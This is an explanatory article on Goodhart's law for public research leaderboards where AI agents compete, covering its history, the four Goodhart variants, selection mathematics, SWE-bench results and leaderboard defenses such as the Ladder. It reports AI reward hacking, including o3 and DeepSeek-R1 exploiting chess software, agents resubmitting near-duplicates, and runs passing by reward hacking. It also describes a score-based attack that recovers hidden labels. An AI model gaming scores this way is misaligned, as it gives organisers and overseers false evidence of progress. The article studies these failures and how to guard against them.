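# Goodhart's law and research agents that compete on a shared public score

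## What Goodhart's law says about a research score

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people or systems optimise it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. People have since applied it to schools, hospitals and sales targets, and it also applies to research in which many contributors compete to raise one published number. Those contributors used to be people but are increasingly AI agents, programs built on language models that write code, run it and act on the results with little supervision.

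Suppose a research group wants a better way to find faults in computer code. It gathers 2,000 short programs, pays experts to label each one as faulty or sound, and publishes the programs without the labels. Anyone can submit a detector to the group's site, which returns the percentage of programs the detector classified correctly and posts it on a leaderboard. A hundred agents each submit a detector, get a score, change something and submit again. After two weeks the top score has risen from 71% to 84%, and the group has to decide how much of that rise reflects better fault detection.

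The *research aim* is what the organisers want to learn or achieve, here a method that finds faults in code generally. A *contributor* is any person, company or AI agent that submits work for scoring. The *shared score* is the leaderboard percentage, which all contributors can see. It stands in for the research aim and ranks every submission. *Drift* is a rise in the shared score without matching progress on the research aim. If the leaderboard shows a gain of thirteen points but the best detector has really become nine points better at finding faults, four points are drift.

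The 2,000 programs and their marks form the *feedback set*, the data used to compute the shared score. Even if the marks are secret, every result contributors see while they work reveals a little about the marks. A *final test* is data on which no contributor received any result before the work ended. The group in the example could have held back another 2,000 programs for this purpose.

In *autoresearch*, an AI agent repeatedly proposes a change, runs the experiment and reads the score. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing the intended task. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) retells the usual example, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in endless loops collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. The paper also cites tests in which language models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to beat a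 chess engine and often exploited flaws in the game's software once legal play looked hopeless.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, which looked manageable, in order to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, concedes that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway. Even so, the writer was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

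Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference volume, which included two of his papers, the following year. He meant the line as a joke with some limited observation behind it. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said this throwaway line had made him better known than perhaps hundreds of serious academic articles.

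Economists had a more developed version in the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. According to the reposted account, this is the core of Goodhart's law, but the critique leaves out that authorities who set a target also want to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice so that they can claim success, and the organisers of a leaderboard are in the same position.

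The wording that most people now quote came 22 years later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the spread of audit in British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence in a book on accountability the year before. Strathern gave the example of exams. The more everyone expects a good result, the less the result distinguishes one student from another. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and also stronger because it leaves out his "tend to".

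Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, independently formulated a similar law. Versions of it go back to 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that it arguably has precedence. Campbell held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In 1976 he applied this to school tests. He thought a test may be a good indicator of what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching, but once the scores become the goal of the teaching, they stop indicating much and the teaching gets worse. Campbell's law thus covers harm to the activity being measured, which for a leaderboard would be the research, while Goodhart's remark concerns only the failure of the indicator.

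### Four ways for the score and the aim to separate

None of these sentences describes a mechanism. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed four mechanisms in a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and his later paper with David Manheim defined them and added small models. In the paper, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, so the regulator accepts every option for which *M* reaches some threshold. On a leaderboard, the organisers are the regulator, the submissions are the options, *G* is the research aim and *M* is the shared score.

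*Regressional* Goodhart follows from any imperfection in the score. Let *M* equal *G* plus random noise. A submission with a very high score probably has a good deal of both real quality and luck, so selecting on the score also selects for its error. In the fault-finding example, a detector with a true accuracy of 80% will often score a point above or below that on a set of 2,000 programs by chance alone. The leading detector therefore probably owes part of its lead to programs that happened to suit it, and the lead due to luck grows with the number of submissions. The central banks may have had this problem before anyone reacted to their targets, because the measure with the steadiest record was steady partly by luck.

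Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls it by far the most benign of the four. Both are right. An organiser who faces nothing worse should still pick the top entry, because a higher score still means higher expected quality, but should trust the score less. To find out how much less, *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests optimising on one measure and estimating quality on a second measure with independent errors, such as a final test.

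In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the score to values at which nobody had observed its link with the aim. Garrabrant's basketball examples show how this differs from the regressional variant. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best 6-foot-3 player, which is a regressional case. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk, so the ordinary relation between height and skill no longer held at his height. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

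Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant by why the link between score and goal fails. Sometimes the organisers fitted too simple a relationship to too narrow a range, such as a straight line that fits only the middle of a curve. In other cases, the underlying process or the measuring instrument changes its behaviour beyond some point. An anemometer, for example, may read low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A leaderboard can have a similar limit. If the experts marked 3% of the programs wrongly, a perfect detector would score 97%, and a contributor could score higher only by reproducing some of the experts' mistakes.

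The effects described so far involve only choosing among submissions. *Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to raise the score in a way that bypasses the aim. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three structures in which this happens. In one, the aim affects an intermediate quantity, which affects the score, so setting that quantity directly changes the score but not the aim. In another, a common cause drives both, and forcing it to its maximum leaves only unrelated noise in each, so the score no longer tracks the aim. In the third, someone overwrites the score itself, as when a teacher alters grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, gives an example in which the common cause is informativeness. Informative answers tend to be both long and good. A scoring model can learn to reward the length, and the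 system under training then produces longer answers that are no better.

On the fault-finding leaderboard, a contributor could move a detector's cut-off until the share of programs it flags matches the share of faulty ones in the feedback set. This raises accuracy without making the detector any better at telling faulty programs from sound ones.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a contributor whose goal differs from the organisers'. The contributor may want prize money, a customer's attention or a high rank for its own sake, and an agent instructed to maximise the score in effect has the score as its goal. Such a contributor could submit a long series of detectors that change the answer on one program at a time, work out the experts' marks from the changes in the score, and finish with an entry that only stores the answers. The post adds that exploitation is easier at the extremes, where there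 are few cases to manipulate. It also describes the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which fits a story about banks and borrowers adapting to a target.

The 2018 paper and the earlier post draw the line between causal and adversarial Goodhart differently. In the 2018 paper, causal Goodhart is something the regulator does. An example would be the organisers dropping the programs that detectors most often get wrong and then announcing higher scores. When a contributor does the same kind of thing in response to an incentive, the paper calls it a "cobra effect" and classes it as adversarial. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The earlier post doesn't limit who intervenes, which makes it more useful for leaderboards, where contributors do nearly all of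 the intervening. On that reading, "causal" describes how the score rose and "adversarial" describes the aims of whoever raised it. The cut-off trick is causal whether its author wanted to cheat or sincerely thought it was an improvement.

### An overstated score, wasted effort and a real loss

People often use Goodhart's law to describe different problems. The score may exaggerate progress, the work may have stopped producing progress, or the research may be getting worse while the score improves. Recent mathematical work distinguishes these cases by asking what happens to the expected value of the aim as the required score keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the aim and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the score and the aim. The answer depends on how often *ξ* takes very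 large values.

When the aim and the errors are both normally distributed, high scores overstate the aim but still help to select for it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that, if the aim and the error are independent, the expected aim among submissions scoring above a high threshold *m* grows like *a*/(*a* + *b*) times *m*, where *a* is the variance of the aim and *b* is the variance of the error. If the aim's variance is four times the error's, four-fifths of any extra score reflects a real gain in the aim, on average. The correlation between score and aim fades towards zero among the very best entries, so their exact order means little, but the expected aim keeps rising with the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Organisers can still choose the top-scoring entry if they treat its score as an overestimate.

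Optimising a score eventually wastes effort when the aim has a ceiling and the error does not. Suppose the aim is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. At first, higher scores come with a higher expected aim. Above a certain score, the expected aim stops rising, the aim and the score are no longer correlated, and any further gain in score is error. Optimising further does not harm the aim, but it uses computing time that could go to something else. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who work through this example, call the effect a weak Goodhart's law.

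In the strong version, further optimisation does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors are more likely where the aim is low. Above a high threshold *m*, the expected aim then shrinks like (*η*/*m*)^(*b*−1), where *η* is the smallest possible error and *b* now sets how quickly large errors become rare. With *b* = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected aim to a quarter. An organiser who picks the top entry in this case does worse than one who picks a middling entry. Discounting the top entry's score would not help, because the organiser would still have picked the wrong entry.

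All of these look alike on the leaderboard because the shared score rises in each, so telling them apart requires another measurement of the aim. If the score of successive leaders rises by five points on the feedback set but three on a final test, the shared score overstates the improvement; if the final test score stays flat, the recent work has achieved nothing; if it falls, the leaders are getting worse. A final test exposes luck and any fitting to the particular programs in the feedback set, but it doesn't expose flaws common to both sets. If the same experts marked both sets, detectors that had learned a systematic mistake of theirs would still benefit from it on the final test. The adjusted cut-off would also still raise the score if both sets had the same share of faulty programs.

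### Why the law is a tendency

A score can stay useful under heavy optimisation, depending on the properties of its errors. The mathematics does not support a literal reading of Strathern's sentence, which would make every leaderboard a bad measure from the day it opened.

If a score and an aim are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation drops to about 0.54 among the top 1% of submissions by score, so the score is a much poorer guide to which of those submissions is best. As a group, though, they are still excellent. Their average quality is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for a top 1% chosen on the aim itself.

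Selecting only the highest scores is much riskier when errors have a thick tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors and another for normal ones. With thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, they advise against selecting a smaller share than the top 14%. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top half is already risky. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives a limit of roughly the top one in 50 billion. An organiser can measure the correlation before opening a leaderboard, but it can be the same for both kinds of error, so it does not show which kind is present.

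A thin tail is not a guarantee either. In the strong case that Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, where error and aim depend on each other, a thinner tail made the aim fall faster. All of these results are also theorems about distributions that were chosen because they could be solved. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the empirical question of how often real scores have thick-tailed errors as future work.

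Maier and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorems. They consider general-purpose AI systems that are meant to satisfy human preferences. They argue that nobody can write these preferences down as a formula, so nobody can know how the errors of a substitute measure are distributed. The substitute leaves many dimensions of what people want unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. They therefore treat the strong, harmful version of Goodhart's law as a plausible default under continued optimisation. Since nobody can tell beforehand when further optimisation will become harmful, they call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise.

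How much of this carries over to a research score depends on the aim. "Finds faults in code" is far narrower than "satisfies human preferences", and the organisers can measure it again, at some expense, on programs that no contributor has seen. The default that Maier and colleagues describe therefore applies less strongly to a leaderboard with a narrow aim and a good final test than to one whose score stands in for something as loose as "useful safety research". Their point about the breaking point still applies, because a final test gives its results only after the work has ended. A group that relies on one therefore learns that its contributors went too far only after they have done so.

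## Why many contributors make the score less reliable

A large field of contributors can inflate the top scores on a leaderboard even if nobody games it. Suppose each submission has a true quality *Q* and an error *E*, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is *S* = *Q* + *E*. Because quality and error vary equally, each makes up half of any given score on average. A submission that scores 3 therefore has an expected true quality of 1.5.

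The score has a variance of 2, so the first-place submission among *n* has an expected score of √2 times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. Half of that expected score is quality and half is overstatement.

| Submissions | Expected top score | True quality of the top scorer | Overstatement | True quality of the best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
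| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 more than doubles both the overstatement and the winner's quality. This is the benign case of Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which selecting by score overstates quality but does no harm. However, the best submission usually ranks below first place, and the gap in quality between it and the winner grows from 0.45 to 0.95.

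The even split between quality and luck comes from giving both the same variance. In a real contest, the balance depends on how much the submissions differ in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for a choice among three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the three are equally good, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With true values one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the shortfall is only 0.07 and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. A young leaderboard, with some good ideas and many poor ones, is closer to the three-standard-deviation case. Once most contributors have settled on the same good method, their submissions are close in true quality and their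 order depends mostly on luck.

### When only luck separates the entries

In the extreme case, all submissions use the same method and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Suppose the method's true accuracy is 80% and the feedback set has 1,000 items. The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of items, which gives about 1.26 percentage points. The best of 200 independent scores is on average 2.75 standard errors above the mean. The leaderboard would show a gain of about 3.5 points, to 83.5%, even though the method had not improved.

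*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives an extreme example, a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and the organisers might then wrongly announce that coin tosses are predictable. In a more realistic simulation, 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90%. The highest score among them averages 92.9% on 1,000 items and 91.0% on 10,000 items.

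A lucky top score can also hide real progress. With 3,000 items, the best of those 1,000 equal classifiers scores 91.7% on average. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% is better than all of them, but has only a one in ten chance of matching that score. Møllersen and Holsbø point out that the field would wrongly dismiss nine out of ten such improvements.

These figures assume independent errors, but real submissions tend to fail on the same items. This overlap multiplies the lucky gain by about √(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between two entries' results on an item. Two independent entries with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the items. If that share is 92% instead, *ρ* is 0.75 and the gain from 200 seeds falls from 3.5 points to about 1.7. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation with 3,000 items, a correlation of 0.36 cuts the average overstatement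 from 1.73 points to 1.40. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect in image classification, where leading models made such similar predictions that their test set stayed useful for longer than simple theory suggested.

Correlation protects the top score more in some contests than in others, though. Entries that fail together also get lucky together, so the scores on the whole leaderboard can be too high or too low. In the simulation, correlation roughly doubled the spread of the top score, and the upper end of its 95% range stayed at 92.1% after rounding.

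A contributor can produce such draws deliberately by submitting almost the same work repeatedly, which is called *near-duplicate resubmission*. The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact later saw this among its own agents. It need not be dishonest, since an agent that reruns its method until the score goes up may record each rerun as an experiment.

### Why contributors put their time into the score

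So far the contributors have not responded to the score, but in practice a reward for the score affects how they spend their time. The standard account is an economic model by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

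In the model, the worker divides time between an unmeasured task, *t*₁, and a measured one, *t*₂. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate *α* times the measured result. How tiring the work is depends only on the total time spent. The worker is content to work up to some number of hours without a bonus. The unmeasured task is essential, meaning the employer gets nothing of value if *t*₁ is zero.

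Under these assumptions the best bonus is zero. Any positive *α* makes an hour on the measured task worth more to the worker than an hour on the other, so the worker spends all their time on it and the employer gets nothing of value. With *α* = 0 the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. The result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't rely on the usual argument that fixed wages protect workers from bad luck.

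The conclusion is weaker when the tasks help each other. In a more general version, the best bonus is proportional to *B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The labels are reversed here, so task 1 is the measured one. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, *C*₂₂ is how fast the cost of the unmeasured task rises, and *C*₁₂ is how work on one task affects the cost of the other. If the tasks compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, perhaps even negative. If work on one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. Both can happen on the same leaderboard. Faster experiment code helps a contributor both raise the score and understand the problem, but a night of computing spent on new seeds can't be used to test a new idea.

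In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer sets the bonus for one worker. A contest has many contributors, and much of the reward for first place, such as publicity or a job offer, is outside the organisers' control. The organisers also can't usually tell contributors how to divide their time. An AI agent told only to raise the score is like a worker whose entire pay is the bonus.

Competing for rank adds further pressure, as an invented game illustrates. Two contributors have one hour each. An hour of real work adds 1 to a contributor's score and 1 to the research aim. An hour spent only on raising the score adds 2 to the score and nothing to the aim. The higher score wins a prize, and a tie gives each contributor a 50% chance of winning it.

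If both contributors do real work, they tie at 1 and the aim advances by 2. If one then switches to score work, that contributor is certain to win. If the other has already switched, a contributor who keeps doing real work is certain to lose, and switching restores the tie. Score work therefore raises a contributor's chance of winning by 50 percentage points whatever the other does, so both choose it and tie at 2. The top score is then double what it would be if both did real work, but the aim has not advanced and neither contributor is more likely to win the prize.

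Caring about the research may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose each contributor values a unit of progress at 30% of the prize. Both would prefer that they both do real work, but each would still gain half a prize by switching and lose only progress they value at 30% of one. Only a contributor who values a unit of progress at more than half the prize would refuse to switch.

The same game has a different outcome with a hundred contributors. If each values a unit of progress at 8% of the prize, and those tied for first place share the prize equally, the game settles with twelve contributors doing score work and 88 doing real work. A thirteenth who switched to score work would get 7.7% of the prize, less than the 8% they would give up by abandoning real work. The real work advances the aim by 88 units, but all twelve entries tied for first are worthless, so an organiser who looks only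 at the winners finds none of that progress.

The game's result depends on the assumption that an hour of score work raises the score twice as much as an hour of real work. This is often false at the start of a contest, because large real improvements are still easy to find. As they run out, each hour of real work raises the score by less, while trying new seeds or fitting a cut-off more closely may still raise it about as much as before. Contributors can therefore start with real work and switch to score work later without any change in their motives.

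### Which failures need more than one contributor

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends Manheim's work with Garrabrant on the four variants of Goodhart's law to agents that affect one another. It lists five failure modes: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. Coordination failure depends on having several contributors, accidental steering depends on it in part, and the other three do not.

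*Accidental steering* occurs when agents jointly push a system further than any expected. In Manheim's toy model, the metric tracks the goal up to a threshold, after which more optimisation harms the goal. No agent can push the metric past the threshold alone, but together they do. His example is regional fishing fleets that each see only their local stock and together cause a collapse. He also cites work by Smaldino and McElreath on academics who each find new ways to relax statistical rigour.

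A limit on submissions per contributor can fail in this way. Suppose the organisers allow ten each, and every submission has a true accuracy of 80% and is scored on 1,000 items. If the scores are independent, the best of one contributor's ten is about 1.9 points too high. The best of the thousand from a hundred contributors is about 4.1 points too high, even though everyone kept to the limit. One contributor with a thousand submissions would have caused the same overstatement, and Manheim says that accidental steering looks much like the single-agent failure. But with a hundred contributors, checking each one's conduct would not reveal the problem.

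In a *coordination failure*, two or more agents get in each other's way although their goals are compatible. Manheim models this with agents that bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent's share is proportional to its bid, but whatever it spends on bidding is no longer available for using the resource. His example is research funding, where scientists applying for grants use up time they could have spent on science.

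When bidders compete for a fixed resource, the waste grows with the number of bidders. If they all value the resource equally and care only about their own share, then in the standard equilibrium *n* bidders spend a total of (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value. Two bidders spend half of the value, ten spend 90% and a hundred spend 99%. First place on a leaderboard resembles such a resource, because there is only one first place however much computing the contributors buy. Bids in the model produce nothing, while some of the work in a contest produces research, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits work done only to raise the score. The two contributors who would both have preferred real work are an example of this waste.

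Manheim describes the remaining modes using one opponent and one victim. In *adversarial optimisation*, the opponent exploits weaknesses in the victim's model of the situation. *Input spoofing and filtering* means planting false evidence or hiding true evidence, and *goal co-option* means tampering with the system that the victim relies on. On a leaderboard, the organisers can be the victim, so a single contributor is enough for any of these modes. That contributor might exploit a gap in the scoring rules, supply a misleading result, or alter the scoring program.

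Having more contributors still makes such failures more likely. If each contributor independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in the scoring program, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred contributors finds it. Contributors can also use these methods against one another, for instance by holding back their best entry until the last day so that rivals underestimate the score they have to beat. Manheim notes that his list leaves out strategies where several agents cooperate to manipulate a system, so it probably understates what a large group could do.

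### What contributors gain from seeing each other's work

A public score shows contributors how they rank. Many contests also publish the submissions, so contributors can build on a real improvement the day it appears, but they can also copy an exploit. Participants in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest copied one another's methods.

Copying also lets luck accumulate. Suppose someone takes the leading entry and makes a change that affects ten of the 1,000 items, with each affected item as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On average, the score stays the same. But if contributors try 200 such changes independently, the best will probably gain about eight items, or 0.8 points. The others copy the new leading entry, keep its lucky gains and try another 200 changes. After four rounds, the top score may have risen by around three points with no improvement in the method.

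The entries in each round are almost identical, and this correlation reduces the lucky gain from any one round, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* suggests. But the gains add up across rounds because each round starts from the luckiest result of the last. Using earlier scores to choose the next submission to the same feedback set is called *adaptive reuse*. One contributor can do this alone, but a public archive of submissions lets a hundred contributors do it together, as if one person had made all the submissions.

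Visibility also encourages contributors to race. A contributor who finds a promising change can submit it immediately or spend two days checking whether it holds up on other data. If rivals post new entries every few hours, a contributor who stops to check may lose the lead. Once a rival has published the unchecked version, the careful contributor must also decide whether to build on it. Copying and racing both push contributors towards variations on the leading entry, because a new approach usually scores worse at first and takes longer to produce gains.

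### Neighbours on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, shows how close the scores in a mature field can become. The test has 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch for each problem, which counts as solved if the patched code passes a set of tests. Companies and university groups submit their agents, and the maintainers publish whether each agent solved each problem.

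In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the July 2026 leaderboard. The top two entries had each solved 396 problems. The top ten had all solved the same 285 problems and none had solved another 51, so their results differed on the remaining 164. Among the strongest 16 systems, the stronger of a pair typically solved 93.5% of the problems the weaker one solved, compared with about 77.4% if successes had been spread across problems at random.

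This is evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show that copying caused it. Much of the overlap is probably due to some problems being easier than others. Human annotators had estimated that 49% of the 285 problems solved by all ten systems would take less than 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 that none solved. Many of the systems also run on the same few language models. The excess over the random figure was largest among the weakest systems, which are unlikely to have become similar by copying the leaders.

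The overlap leaves little information for ranking. Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically differed by one solved problem in total but had different results on 61 problems, so one system might have solved 31 that the other missed and missed 30 that the other solved. Liu and colleagues compared all 29 neighbouring pairs and found no statistically significant differences. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 problems and a much wider range of systems, the same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs, so it can detect differences when they are large enough.

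The tests that decide whether a patch works have errors of their own. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write extra tests, first to cover code that the original tests never ran and then to catch patches that looked right but were wrong. In one problem, a correct patch had to convert a database password to text before using it. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Across the top thirty agents, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed before. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

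Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, combined these corrected verdicts with the official leaderboard of September 2026. For the median agent in the top thirty, the stronger tests rejected 17.7% of passing patches. The rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, and this unequal error can change the ranking. After allowing for chance, Dong and colleagues put the spread between agents at about 2 percentage points. Neighbouring agents are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so differences in how much the original tests inflate each agent's score are several times larger than the differences that determine rank.

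Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Dong and colleagues found that deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8 pairs. The original order of neighbours was so fragile that any disturbance of this size would have reshuffled it, and the corrected order of neighbours is no more trustworthy. The correction was more informative about larger differences. Before it, 23 of the top thirty were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and afterwards the leading group had five members. All of this assumes that the stronger tests are correct, but language models wrote them and they may reject some valid patches.

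Some of the crowding at the top comes from how benchmarks turn results into a score. Dong and colleagues reanalysed ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a solution can always be improved further. Its official graded score separated the ten best models into three groups. When they counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten became indistinguishable, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that human. A pass mark removes real differences among strong entries, so errors determine their order, as in the late stage of the selection model.

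Graded scores do not always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass or fail already separated the leading models, the graded version separated them slightly less well. Dong and colleagues also warn that contributors can game a graded objective, so it still needs a strict check that each solution is valid. In their rerun of 13 command-line tasks, two runs by one model passed through reward hacking. Both stood out once the researchers printed the measured quantity instead of only pass or fail.

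## Competitions among people and companies: Kaggle, ImageNet and Chatbot Arena

Researchers worried about adaptive reuse long before AI agents entered contests. By 2015 the website Kaggle was hosting competitions in which hundreds of people tried to predict hidden labels for prize money, and research groups had spent years comparing their methods on the same few public sets of images. When researchers checked the scores in both places, they found much less drift than theory had led them to fear. The record of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which AI companies compete for users' votes, is worse and more disputed.

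### How scores give away hidden labels

A test set gives a fair estimate of a program's accuracy as long as nobody has used it to build the program. Under that condition, even a very large number of submissions does limited harm. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from the standard bound, which says that the chance that any of *k* scores is wrong by more than *ε* is at most 2*k*·exp(−2*ε*²*n*), where *n* is the number of test items. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of the truth. With a million submissions, that margin would widen only to 4.7 points.

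The bound no longer applies once contributors react to their scores. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that when a team changes its model after seeing a score, the model becomes dependent on the test data. The team's score can then keep rising while its performance on new data stays the same.

This can happen even if contributors never see any labels. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that uses only the published scores. Suppose the hidden labels are 4,000 coin tosses. The attacker submits 1,000 random guesses at the whole list, each of which typically scores 0.8 points above or below 50%. The attacker discards every guess that scored below 50% and, for each item, takes a majority vote among the 500 or so that remain.

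On average, each remaining guess is right on about 50.6% of the items. This small excess adds up over 500 votes, so the combined entry is right on about 61% of the feedback set. The luckiest single guess would have scored only about 52.6%. On any other data, the combined entry is still right half the time.

The gain grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many guesses produce about twice the gain. Blum and Hardt show that the attack works even when the published scores are rounded, as long as the rounding error is below 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 items. Kaggle was publishing scores to five decimal places. An honest contributor does something similar, but less efficiently, by keeping the changes that raised the score and dropping those that lowered it. Each new submission then carries a little information about the hidden labels.

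### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Scientists in other fields often guard against this problem by preregistering a study, which means fixing its design before they see the data. A contest with a live leaderboard can't do that, because contributors are supposed to learn from their scores. Dwork and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), proposed limiting what each score reveals. Their method, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data, which the contributor already has, with its score on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, so the contributor learns almost nothing new about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. The hidden set stays reliable for many rounds, whatever strategy the contributor follows, but a contributor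 who keeps overfitting eventually uses it up.

Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about *n*² such questions (*Climbing a shaky ladder*, 2017). Blum and Hardt avoided this limit by requiring an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all a leaderboard needs.

Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with a margin *η* that the organisers choose in advance. It computes the score of each new submission and compares it with the contributor's published best. If the new score is higher by more than *η*, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of *η* and publishes it. Otherwise it publishes the old best again. With a margin of one percentage point, a series of six submissions might go like this:

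| Submission | Score on the feedback set | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 71% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 71% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 73% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 73% |
| 5 | 73.9% | 73% |
| 6 | 74.3% | 74% |

Submission 4 was worse than its predecessor and submission 5 was better, but the contributor got the same answer for both, so it can't help them choose between the two. The Ladder also weakens the coin-toss attack. With a one-point margin, the published score would change only two or three times over 1,000 random guesses, so the attacker would have two or three useful guesses to combine instead of 500.

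Blum and Hardt prove that, for a suitable margin, the published best stays close to the true quality of the best submission throughout the contest. With high probability, the error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), no matter how the contributor chooses the *k* submissions. Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, the error grows slowly with extra submissions, whereas the error of Kaggle's method can grow as √(*k*/*n*). They also show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*).

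The Ladder's proven guarantee is very loose for a contest of ordinary size. With 4,000 items, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, the formula in the paper only limits the error to about 22 points, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to five points would take around 350,000 items. The Ladder did far better in practice. When Blum and Hardt ran a version of the attack designed to work against it, the bias was no larger than the best random guess would show by chance.

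The version Blum and Hardt tested calculates its margin automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items and *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new entry and the old best. On 4,000 items, an entry has to gain half a point if its results differ from the old best on 10% of the items, but only 0.2 points if they differ on 2%. This helps honest contributors who make small improvements, but a near-duplicate with no real improvement also has about a one in six chance of passing at the first attempt. Each success raises the score that the next entry has to beat. Blum and Hardt describe the rule as mainly a heuristic.

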